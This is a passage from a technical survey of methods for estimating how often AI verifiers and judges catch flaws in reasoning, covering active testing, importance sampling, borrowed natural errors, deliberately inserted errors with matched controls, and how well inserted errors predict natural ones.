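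The estimate is most precise when the chance of drawing each case is proportional to its loss. If losses are either 0 or 1, that means drawing only the verifier's mistakes, which the tester doesn't know in advance. The tester therefore uses the surrogate to predict the losses. Because these predictions may be badly wrong, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of uniform sampling so that every case has some chance of selection.

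Berrada and colleagues tried active testing on language models that classified short texts, for example by whether a sentence was positive or negative. They built the surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a model's prompt. Active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

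The method did badly in one setting, where the surrogate and the model under test were the same 70-billion-parameter model. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to many wrong labels in the dataset. Wrong labels probably hurt so much because a mislabelled case looks like a mistake that the surrogate rated as unlikely, and such mistakes get the largest weights. A subtle flaw that both the surrogate and the verifier miss would have the same effect if an expert happened to find it.

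Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a way to use cheap predicted labels without trusting them. They replace each loss ℓ with

ℓ − λ × (ℓ̃ − R̃)

where ℓ̃ is the loss the case would have if the predicted label were right, R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over the whole pool, and λ controls the size of the adjustment. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for a fixed λ a poor predictor can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. With the best λ, and the same sampling probabilities, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. The method beat existing ones on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables. Neither group tested verifiers of reasoning, where surrogates may be much worse at guessing which cases contain mistakes.

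### Making rare flaws more common

A tester who controls the model that writes the reasoning can make it produce flaws more often, instead of relying on ordinary sampling to find rare ones. Estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes around 10 million ordinary samples, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing outputs from a shifted model, q, in which the rare event occurs more often than in the original model, p. Each output y gets a weight equal to its probability under p divided by its probability under q:

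estimate = (1/n) × Σ Φ(y_i) × p(y_i)/q(y_i)

Φ(y) is 1 if the event occurs in y and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of outputs. Both probabilities can be computed because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Suppose the original model writes a flawed proof once in 1,000 attempts and the shifted model once in five. If the shift makes every flawed proof 200 times as likely, each gets a weight of 1/200. About 100 of 500 outputs from the shifted model would be flawed, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/200)/500, or 0.001. The original model would probably have produced no flawed proof in 500 attempts.

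Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the shifted model by adjusting the original's parameters. They train it with a smooth score that pulls it towards the event and a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For events such as the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That precision is useful for telling a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but far too crude for estimating a detection rate.

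The shifted model may also make some kinds of flaw more common but not others. If it writes many algebra slips but hardly any circular arguments, a typical sample will contain no circular arguments and the estimate will be too low. When one does appear, its weight may be very large.

For reasoning, the greater difficulty is Φ, because no program can recognise unsound reasoning as reliably as it can check for a particular token. Using the verifier under test as Φ would only estimate how often it rejects outputs. Someone still has to read the outputs and recognise the flaws, though in the example above one output in five would now be flawed instead of one in 1,000. The tester could then estimate the detection rate by dividing the total weight of the flawed outputs that the verifier rejects by the total weight of all the flawed outputs. This method doesn't work for textbooks or human proofs,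 because it requires adjusting the parameters of the model that generates the text.

Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 1 in 100,000. They define the stages using a score for how close each output is to failure, which they build from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. Where the score only approximates the failure they care about, they multiply the estimate by precision/recall. Recall is the share of real failures that the score detects, so a tester with no labelled flaws can't calculate the correction. They tested the method on misread handwritten digits and on attempts to make a chatbot break its rules.

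### Comparing two verifiers

A tester can also reduce hand labeling by running a second verifier and reading only the cases where the two disagree. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* to check a filter used in their benchmark of proof style. The filter uses an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to decide whether a solution's final answer is correct and whether its argument is complete. They compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 random solutions and settled the disagreements by hand, which gave the filter an accuracy of 93.5% (187 of 200).

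This procedure counts every agreement as correct. If both models had accepted the same ten flawed proofs, the filter's real accuracy would have been 88.5%, but the procedure would have missed those errors because the models agreed. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the verifiers agree, and weight the results as in any other targeted review.

The overlap between two verifiers gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one verifier catches 30 confirmed flaws and another catches 24, with 20 in common, so that together they have found 34. The second verifier caught 20 of the first one's 30, or two-thirds. If its 24 are also two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 36 in total, two of which both verifiers missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The estimate relies on a strong assumption,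 that the second verifier is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the first one caught it. In practice, obvious flaws are easier for both to catch than subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than 36.

### Borrowing natural errors

When a search finds too few flaws, testers can take natural errors from harder problems, weaker models or people, such as students sitting exams. ProcessBench, DeltaBench and FindTheFlaws contain errors that testers can use this way, though some of those in FindTheFlaws are not natural.

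For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so its mix of sound and flawed cases is artificial. The expert annotators could consult reference solutions and marked only the earliest faulty step, because later steps may follow correctly from a false premise. The first three experts agreed immediately on 95.9% of the GSM8K solutions labelled sound, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

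The verifier had to name the earliest faulty step to get credit for a flawed solution, so its detection rate may be higher than the share of flaws it located. Results for three verifiers show how much difficulty matters:

| Verifier | Flaws located, GSM8K | False rejections, GSM8K | Flaws located, Omni-MATH | False rejections, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 2.1% | 74.8% | 8.3% |
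| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 8.8% | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 17.1% | 14.0% | 58.1% |

Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold of Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model, on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the model rejected most of the sound solutions and located few of the flaws. Retuning the threshold on Omni-MATH raised its combined score only from 21.0 to 23.1 out of 100. A tester with only the GSM8K results would have had no warning of the poor performance on Omni-MATH.

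All three verifiers date from 2024, and o1-mini had the best overall score in the study. Kong and colleagues found that two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still miss many flaws in harder work.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from 1,236 long chains of thought in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, generated by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. Automatic checks selected chains likely to contain errors, and people with master's or doctoral degrees then labelled them section by section. Selecting chains this way saved labour, but the share of flawed chains in DeltaBench can't be used to estimate prevalence as a result.

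Verifiers had to find every flawed section in chains that averaged 16 sections each. The best verifier, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score (which combines the share of flawed sections found with the share of flags that are right) of 40.8%. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found 30% of the flawed sections, and 35% of its flags were right. He and colleagues set new thresholds for such models because they doubted that thresholds from datasets like ProcessBench would work for long chains.

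Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, cover more subjects, including medicine, law and Lojban, a constructed language. They measured how often a verifier could name the actual flaw as well as whether it could tell sound work from flawed. A verifier gets no credit for naming the flaw if it rejects for the wrong reason. The collection mixes natural errors with written ones:

| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Flaws named by the best model |
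|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural: GPT-4's own mistakes on medical questions | 80% |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | Mixed: models argued for answers they had been assigned, half of them wrong | 82% to 87% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Written: a model inserted errors into expert solutions, and people reviewed them | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Written: a model drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised many of them | 69% |
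| Python650 | Mixed: a model inserted bugs into code, then argued about whether the code worked, sometimes on instruction | 77%, or 40% if the argument reached the right verdict |

The strongest models in the study were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. For anyone searching for unnoticed flaws, the gap between the two Python650 results matters most. When an argument was wrong about whether the code worked, the best model named the flaw 77% of the time and human experts 60%. When an argument's verdict was right but its reasoning was faulty, those figures fell to 40% and 26%. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be because experts disagreed about what counted as the flaw. Even so, a verifier tested mainly on flaws that lead to wrong answers will probably seem better than it is at finding flaws behind right answers.

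Even the natural errors in Adversarial MedQA are a selected sample. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and they excluded 97 of the 319 questions from their main results because neither of the two clinicians reviewing each one reached the answer in the key. Excluding them made the labels more reliable but may have removed some of the hardest cases.

Borrowed flaws can give the wrong detection rate even if every label is correct, because the rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of calculation slips and 30% of unjustified assumptions. If the borrowed flaws are 80% slips and 20% unjustified assumptions, it will catch 82% of them. If the target data has the reverse mix, it will catch only 43%. The mix can differ considerably between models. In DeltaBench, calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3.1% of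 DeepSeek-R1's.

A tester who knows the mix of error types in both the test data and the target data can reweight the results by type, but the verifier's detection rate for each type may also change with the problem's difficulty or the reasoning's author. Testing on weaker models' errors on easy problems is likely to make a verifier look too good, while testing on errors from harder problems may make it look too poor. In a study by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at criticising its own reasoning than at criticising that of similar models. If the same model will write and check the reasoning, testing it on other models' flaws will probably overstate how many it catches.

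## Testing with deliberately inserted errors

Natural errors borrowed from elsewhere are often the wrong kind for the target data, and someone has to find and label each one. A tester who inserts an error into sound reasoning knows what the error is and where it is, and can compare the verifier's verdicts on the original and altered versions. Software engineers have used a similar method, called mutation testing, since the 1970s. They insert a known defect into a working program, creating a "mutant", and check whether the test suite fails.

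Software engineers can run a mutant, a deliberately altered copy of a program, to see whether its output has changed. But an altered argument may still reach a true conclusion, so the tester needs another way to establish that the alteration created a flaw.

### The procedure

1. Choose reasoning with strong evidence of soundness, such as a formally checked proof or a solution that several experts have read line by line. A correct final answer is not enough.
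2. Choose a type of error, preferably one that the verifier will meet in use.
3. Alter one step so that it contains the error.
4. Carry the change through the later steps, so that nothing else is wrong.
5. Confirm that the result is unsound.
6. Run the verifier separately on the altered case and its matched control, in random order and without any sign of which is which.

The tester inserts the student's error into the sound proof about two odd numbers by changing 2j + 1 to 2k + 1 in the first line, then changes the sum to match, from 2(j + k + 1) to 2(2k + 1). Otherwise the sum would contain a j that the proof never introduces, and a verifier could reject the proof for that reason without detecting the real flaw. The tester can confirm that the altered proof is unsound by pointing to a case it doesn't cover, such as 3 + 5. The original proof serves as the control.

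A program can work out the consequences of an inserted error if the reasoning is a record of actions in a simulated environment. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, and then either issue a refund or escalate the case. A fixed script handles every case correctly. To insert an error, a program edits one of the script's actions and replays the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment. If the edit makes the agent ask about a product that doesn't exist, the new record includes the resulting failed lookup.

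The replay did not cover the agent's final message, so the program kept the script's original reply. As a result, in 75 of the 300 faulty records, the agent refunds the wrong amount but tells the customer the right one. A judge reading the whole record could notice this mismatch instead of the fault. When a language model ran the desk, all 20 of its refund messages gave the amount it had actually refunded, so real mistakes would probably not come with this clue.

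### Alterations that create no flaw

If the tester renames j and k to m and n throughout the odd-number proof, every line with algebra changes but the proof is as sound as before. Software engineers call a mutant that behaves exactly like the original program an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect one. If the tester labels an equivalent mutant as flawed, the verifier is marked wrong for correctly accepting it.

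Small details decide whether an alteration creates a flaw. Renaming j to m is harmless, but renaming it to k creates a flaw because k is already in use, so a program that renames variables must check for this. Changing 2j + 1 to 2j − 1 makes the sum in the next line wrong, but if the tester also corrects the sum to 2(j + k), the proof is sound again, because 2j − 1 also covers every odd number.

If a share e of the altered cases is actually sound, the measured detection rate is

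(1 − e) × D + e × F

where D and F are the true detection and false-rejection rates. With D at 95%, F at 5% and e at 10%, the measured rate is 86%. A developer who tried to close the remaining gap would be training the verifier to reject sound work.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests process reward models on 6,216 mathematical solutions, most of which GPT-4o altered in one of eight ways. One type of alteration, used in 758 solutions, is equivalent by design because it adds steps that the solution doesn't need. It is reasonable to test whether verifiers detect redundancy, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, so these cases don't belong in a detection rate for unsound reasoning.

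Harmless alterations make useful controls. When a language model writes the error, the altered step may differ in style from the text around it, and a verifier might react to the style. To check for this, the tester can ask the same model to reword the original step without changing its meaning. A verifier that accepts the original but rejects the reworded version is probably responding to the wording.

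### Rules, language models and experts

| Source of the errors | Cost | Variety | Certainty that the result is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Very low per case once someone has written the rules | Only what the rules can produce | High if the reasoning has a fixed format and the rule always breaks it |
| Language models | Low per attempt, though filtering may discard most attempts | Wide, but one model's errors may resemble each other | Moderate, so people need to check a sample |
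| Experts | High | Wide, but with few cases | High if a second expert agrees |

Rules can produce thousands of cases with little variety. For one of Mohammadi's six fault types, the program adds an invented promise to the agent's final message, choosing from a list of four sentences. A judge caught the sentence about a voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 cases. Its 18% detection rate for this fault therefore mostly reflects how often the program happened to pick the voucher sentence. The 50 cases provide little more evidence than four would about how the judge would handle other invented promises.

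Language models can write errors that depend on what a particular argument claims. For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. The model listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim while keeping the paper coherent. A fresh copy of the same model discarded the errors it considered too easy. It then searched the altered papers for the remaining errors, knowing that each paper contained one, and Xi and colleagues discarded the errors it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors remained, compared with 39% of Gemini's 4,025. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers.

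Human annotators checked 58 of the errors and judged 57 valid, so the labels are fairly reliable. But the filtering makes the errors much harder to find than a typical model-written error. It also puts a model at a disadvantage on errors it wrote itself, because the filtering removed the ones it could find. GPT-5 located 30.9% of its own surviving errors and 44.0% of Gemini's. Other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, so part of that gap comes from difficulty. Xi and colleagues excluded models' results on their own errors from the ranking.

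PRMBench altered solutions in which people had marked every step correct, which is good evidence that the originals were sound. Five volunteers then checked 10% of the altered solutions and judged just over 92% of those alterations correct and reasonable. The rest may include some equivalent mutants, which are alterations that don't introduce an error.

Collections of expert-written errors tend to be small. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah, who wrote one error into each of 13 papers by hand. Even if a verifier caught all 13 errors, its miss rate could still be 21%. A tester can reduce the experts' work by having a model draft the errors for them to revise, as Recchia and colleagues did for part of FindTheFlaws.

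### Comparing each case with its control

Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of the altered cases but also 40% of the controls. Its detection rate is high, but it separates the two groups by only 50 percentage points. This difference is Youden's J, with the altered cases counted as flawed and the controls as sound.

With matched pairs, the tester can also calculate how precise the separation is. Let b be the number of pairs in which the verifier rejects only the altered case, c the number in which it rejects only the control, and n the number of pairs:

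separation = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 55 and c is 5 in 100 pairs, the separation is 50 points with a standard error of 5.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 62 points.

Mohammadi's results show how much the controls matter. Two of the judges used the same language model with 14 billion parameters (14B), and a third used a smaller one:

| Judge | Faulty records flagged | Clean records flagged | Separation in matched pairs |
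|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, shown only the request and final message | 61.3% | 33% | 16.3 points |
| 14B, shown everything and told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% | 82.9 points |
| 8B, shown everything and told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% | −1.2 points |

The 8B judge had the highest detection rate, but it flagged 397 of the 400 records, including every clean one, so it was useless for deciding which records to accept.

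For the first judge, subtracting the overall flag rate for clean records from the rate for faulty ones gives 28.3 points, compared with 16.3 from matched pairs. The estimates differ mainly because the judge flagged some scenarios much more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean records in three scenarios that required escalation. Some faults only made sense where a refund was due, so the faulty records included more of the scenarios that the judge tended to flag even without a fault. Comparing each faulty record with its own clean version corrects for this.

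Four of the six fault types leave the final message unchanged, so the first judge received the same text for the faulty record as for its clean twin and could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, with zero separation. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the range fell to 20–26% and the separation remained zero.

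PRMBench reports accuracy on sound and erroneous steps separately, which allows a similar comparison without matched pairs. GPT-4o flagged 58.2% of the erroneous steps and 17.1% of the sound ones, a separation of 41 points. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, flagged 21.2% and 4.5%, a separation of 17 points. Skywork-PRM-7B, which had rejected most of the sound Omni-MATH solutions in Zheng and colleagues' study, flagged almost four times as many of the erroneous steps as ReasonEval-7B (79.7%), but it also flagged 69.9% of the sound ones, so its separation was 10 points. Song and colleagues give Skywork-PRM-7B an overall score of 65.1 in one table and 36.2 in another, so one set of its figures may be wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

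### Choosing controls that expose shortcuts

A verifier may detect inserted errors by relying on a feature that usually accompanies them. The original text is a poor control if it lacks that feature. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, therefore used three controls for each error. They tested whether judges could tell when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher records replacements, so the labels needed no annotators.

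The test uses 48 cases in which a new document replaced an old one. In each case, the faulty answer cites the old document after it was replaced, and three correct answers serve as controls. The first control cites the new document. The second gives the same answer as the faulty case, but the question concerns an earlier date, when the old document was still in force. The third cites a different old document that a newer one amended but did not replace. A judge that flags every old document will catch all the faults but fail the second control, as one open model with 32 billion parameters nearly always did in a pilot. A judge that flags an answer whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will fail the third.

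In the main study, four judges read summaries of both documents. Each judge caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 faults and wrongly flagged at most three of the second controls. Each also flagged between six and nine of the third controls, always when the two documents had nearly identical titles. Shah and colleagues later found that replacements repeat much more of the old document's summary than amendments do. The judges may therefore have used this overlap to tell replacements from amendments, which would have made the third control easier than intended.

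In the same study, Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from a record of which documents had been replaced, then gave the judges a line from that record. For the 24 faults whose replacement was missing, the line described the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these faults from the summaries alone, but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. A tester who supplied only complete records would have seen nearly perfect detection and missed the judges' dependence on the record.

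### Crediting the right reason

A verifier can reject an altered case for a reason unrelated to the inserted error. For each pair, testers should therefore record whether the verifier rejected the altered case, whether it named the inserted error, and whether it rejected the control.

With both summaries and no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 43 of the 48 faulty answers and 22 of the 48 controls, which cited the new document, a difference of only 44 points. All 43 objections to faulty answers were that the cited document had been replaced, and none of the 22 objections to controls were. If only that objection counts, the difference is 90 points. The 90-point figure better measures how well the model detects replaced documents. But if a system blocks an answer whenever the model objects for any reason, the 44-point figure better indicates what will happen to sound answers.

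A verifier's score also depends on which reasons it is allowed to give. Shah and colleagues reran the test with the incomplete record and added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 faults, most of which it had previously accepted without objection. These reports count as objections but not as correct identifications, but they would still have alerted a human reviewer.

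In long documents, testers can score the location of the error instead of the explanation. FLAWS asks the verifier for up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance, and gives credit if any of them matches a passage affected by the error. One way to match is to count the word changes needed to turn one passage into the other:

similarity = 1 − (word insertions, deletions and substitutions) / (length of the longer passage)

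Two passages count as a match if their similarity is above 0.5, even when only some sentences of one match the other, or if a language model labels them as one. This automatic scoring differed from the human annotators' judgment in only seven of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed.

GPT-5 did best of five models from 2025, locating 39.1% of the errors with up to ten passages but only 9.0% with its first choice. Grok 4 located almost as many with its first choice, 8.8%, but only 23.4% with up to ten. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages and Grok 4 four or five, so part of GPT-5's lead came from making more guesses. Xi and colleagues tested only altered papers, so their results don't show how many passages the models would flag in the originals.

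Tests that score location still need fault-free controls. Mohammadi's 8B judge flagged almost everything, yet it named the correct step in 222 of its 297 detections. It would have scored 74% on a test that used only faulty records and required the right location. The judge might help a person find the fault in a record already known to contain one, but it could not tell which records contain faults.

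Testers should decide which locations they will accept as correct before they run the verifier. In the altered odd-number proof, the error enters when the student writes both numbers with k, but a verifier could reasonably object to the last line, where the student claims to have covered any two odd numbers. Omissions are even harder to locate. When an agent stopped too early, Mohammadi labelled the last completed step as the fault's location. Under this rule, 34 verdicts counted as wrong because they named a step outside the record, even though a judge that points to the missing next step has arguably found the fault.

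### A verifier tested on altered records

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that checks the explanations language models give for security vulnerabilities in code. Hu and colleagues began with a manual audit in which two security experts read explanations from four models for 64 pairs of functions. Each pair consisted of a vulnerable version, in which the program uses memory after releasing it, and a repaired version. Depending on the model, between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims that the experts could not verify from the code provided. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the audit's table contains no such figure. The closest figure is 61%, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's claims from outside knowledge that were wrong.

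Ordinary prose is hard for a program to alter reliably, so VERA asks the model to write its reasoning as a structured record. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how the state of memory changes along each path through the code, checks for each kind of vulnerability, and gives a verdict. Hu and colleagues defined eight types of failure in such records and wrote 13 rules for inserting them. They produced 2,768 altered records across five classes of vulnerability:

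| Type of failure | Example of an inserted error | Share caught by VERA, by class |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | Add a variable that is not in the code | 53–68% |
| External assumption | Add a claim with no support in the code | 20–47% with GPT-4.1, 90–100% with Mistral Large |
| Wrong change of state | Reverse the order of two changes | 100% |
| Alias error | Remove the steps that track a second name for the same memory | 17–33% with GPT-4.1, 50–100% with Mistral Large |
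| Incomplete trace | Drop a step | 59–71% |
| Fabricated path | Refer to a path the record never declared | 100% |
| Reliance on dead code | Move the evidence into code that can never run | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | Reverse the verdict | 100% |

Ordinary programs handle most of these checks. Language models do most of the work for external assumptions and aliases, where the results depend heavily on the model. (For incomplete traces, the paper's text gives 91.5%, which conflicts with the figures in its own table.)

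Hu and colleagues compared VERA with a language-model judge that read the same records and looked for the same eight types of failure. With GPT-4.1, the judge caught at most half of the wrong changes of state in any class. With Mistral Large, it caught all of them and nearly all of most other types, but it often reported failure types that nobody had inserted.

The design is less informative about false rejections. Hu and colleagues preferred to alter records in which VERA had found no errors, so the evidence that the originals were sound came largely from the verifier under test. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of altered records in which a check reports a failure when the inserted error was of a different type. Since all of these records contain an inserted error, this rate does not measure how often VERA rejects sound reasoning.

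The missing rate matters for the paper's best-known result, that VERA exposes 87% of the errors that free-form judges miss. That figure comes from natural explanations whose errors no one had labelled, and it measures how often VERA and a judge disagreed. A judge reading the free-form explanations found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's programmed checks reported an error in the structured version. VERA was clearly right in some of these cases, such as a record that sets a pointer to null, uses it in the next step and then declares the operation safe. But VERA's check for consistent verdicts alone rejected 64% of the records whose verdicts were correct, and without labelled controls it is unclear how many of those records contained real errors.

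### Repairing the verifier against the test

Inserted errors can show developers what to fix. In *EnterpriseSynth*, Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026) built a validator for the requests that language models write to other software. It compares each request with the software's published specification, so it checks the form of an action rather than a chain of reasoning. They tested it by corrupting valid requests in four ways: using the wrong method, omitting a required parameter, using an invalid address or giving a value of the wrong type. The validator initially caught only 57–80% of the corrupted requests. After repairs, it caught 43 of 44 corrupted requests (98%) and accepted all 45 valid ones.

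Testing with valid requests alone would have missed one bug. The program that read the specifications skipped parameters defined by reference to a shared list, so the validator could not report when a required one was missing. It would still have accepted valid requests. Fixing the bug raised the number of required parameters recognised for GitHub from 67 to 1,721.

Thimmaraju and colleagues also fixed the program that corrupts the requests, so the final test differed from the first and only part of the rise to 98% comes from a better validator. The developers had used the same four kinds of error to find the validator's weaknesses, so the 98% can't be used to predict how well it will do on other kinds. Thimmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that it would still accept a value that has the right type but makes no sense, such as a negative charge. If the test had also included 11 such requests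 and the validator had missed them all, its score would have been 43 out of 55, or 78%.

Developers should set aside some types of error before they start repairing the verifier. New examples of the types they have worked on will show whether a repair works beyond the examples that prompted it, but only the types they set aside can show whether the verifier has improved more generally. If they use the results on those types to make further repairs, they need another set of types for the next test.

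The held-out error types should also come from someone who has not seen the verifier's rules. One of VERA's checks looks for paths not declared in the record, and one of the rules for altering records inserts a reference to such a path. Catching that error every time shows that the check works as programmed, but it adds little evidence about errors its designers did not anticipate.

Repairs to a verifier also need testing on new correct examples. Mohammadi tested a rule-based checker that missed all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Adding a rule that required the standard sequence of actions caught all 50 without flagging any clean record, but the script that produced the clean records always follows that sequence. When a language model acted as the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had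 passed. Some of those runs may have contained real faults, but many had probably reached an acceptable result in a different order. Mohammadi left the rule out of the checker used in the main comparison.

Holding out a few types of error still leaves a lot of uncertainty about other types. Suppose a repaired verifier reliably catches three new types, with 100 cases of each. The 300 cases give a precise detection rate for those three types, but they are a sample of only three for estimating how many other types it would catch. Even if the three were a random sample of the types the verifier might meet, it could still fail to catch up to 63% of those types, by the same exact bound as for individual flaws.

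## Whether inserted errors predict performance on natural ones

Using inserted errors to predict how a verifier will do on natural ones requires an assumption. The strong version is that the verifier catches both kinds at about the same rate. The weak version is only that verifiers rank in the same order on both. The weak version is enough for choosing between two verifiers, but not for judging whether the better one catches enough natural errors to be useful.

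### The case from software testing

The best support for the assumption comes from mutation testing, where it is known as the coupling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, tests that catch small, simple faults will also catch most complex ones. This is plausible because a test suite can catch a small change to one line of a program only if it runs that line on an input for which the change matters and checks the part of the output that the change affects. A suite that does this for thousands of small changes is likely to catch most larger faults too.

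Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They generated about 230,000 mutants and used test suites written by developers and by automatic tools. Suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. The correlation remained when they controlled for how much of the code each suite ran, which could by itself have led some suites to catch more faults of every kind. Two earlier comparisons had used only 12 and 38 real faults, in programs of at most 6,000 lines.

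This evidence favours the weak form of the assumption. Detection rates for mutants and real faults can be strongly correlated even if every suite catches far more of the mutants. How a fault is inserted also matters. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants generated by rules were similar to real faults, but that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If the same is true of reasoning, a test that uses expert-written errors could make a verifier look worse than it is.

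The argument for coupling is weaker for verifiers of reasoning. A test suite's results depend only on what the program does, whereas a verifier processes the text of the argument and can respond to anything in it that tends to accompany an inserted error. The verifier may also contain a check for exactly the error that the tester inserts, as VERA did for undeclared paths.

Software researchers can also check the assumption against real faults. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) provides a database of 357 reproducible bugs, built because real bugs are difficult to extract and researchers often used mutants or hand-seeded faults instead. Most areas of reasoning have no comparable collection of real errors.

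A reasoning verifier's performance on inserted errors may not predict its performance on natural ones if the inserted errors are a different mix of types, if they are easier or harder than natural errors of the same type, or if inserting them leaves traces in the text.

### A different mix of types

Inserted errors can differ in type from those in the target data, just as borrowed ones can. In this example, the tester inserts mostly arithmetic slips because they are easy to produce:

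| Type of error | Detection rate | Share of inserted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Unjustified step | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Omitted case | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| All errors | | 78% detected | 45.5% detected |

The overall detection rate drops by 32.5 points, and the ranking of verifiers can also change. A second verifier that catches 70% of errors of every type would score lower than this one on the inserted errors but much higher on the natural ones.

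A tester who knows the natural mix can correct for this by reweighting. If w is the natural share of each type and D is the detection rate measured on inserted errors of that type, then

estimated natural detection rate = Σ w × D

standard error = √(Σ w² × D × (1 − D) / n)

where n is the number of inserted cases of each type. With 100 inserted errors in the mix shown above, the standard error is 3.5 points for the inserted mix but 9.1 points after reweighting to the natural mix, because most of the weight now falls on ten omitted cases. Inserting 10 slips, 30 unjustified steps and 60 omitted cases instead would bring it down to 4.5 points.

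However, a tester who lacks natural errors usually doesn't know the natural mix either. If only ten natural errors are known and six of them are omitted cases, the 95% interval for the true share of omitted cases runs from 26% to 88%. Even if the other errors keep the same one-to-three ratio of slips to unjustified steps, the verifier's detection rate on natural errors could be from about 35% to 59%. Reweighting also can't help with a type of error that the tester never inserted.

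Omissions are a likely source of trouble. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people explanations in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Some explanations were clean, and others had an inserted omission (a missing premise or step), contradiction or invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error:

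| Explanation | Share in which people reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Park and colleagues then looked for the same types of error in explanations that six models had written without any inserted errors. Omissions were the most common type for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. These are probably shares of the errors. The paper describes them as shares of all the explanations it profiled, but it gives one of the models, GPT-5.2, an overall error rate of only 23%. People would detect 58% of errors if the three inserted types were equally common. If 60% of natural errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, people would detect 51%.

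These figures depend on what counts as an omission. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have accepted some explanations because the missing step was too obvious to state. In those cases, the alteration may not have created a flaw. GPT-5.2 did the profiling, and two annotators checked a subset and agreed on 92% of it. The material involved moral judgment, so the share of omissions in mathematical proofs could be quite different.

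A model's detection rate for omissions also depended on the instructions it received. It caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, and with each prompt it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations. With a third prompt that specifically asked about omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations. Testers should therefore use the prompt they plan to deploy. If that prompt lists the types of error they inserted, the test may overstate how well the verifier will detect types that aren't on the list.

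### Different difficulty within a type

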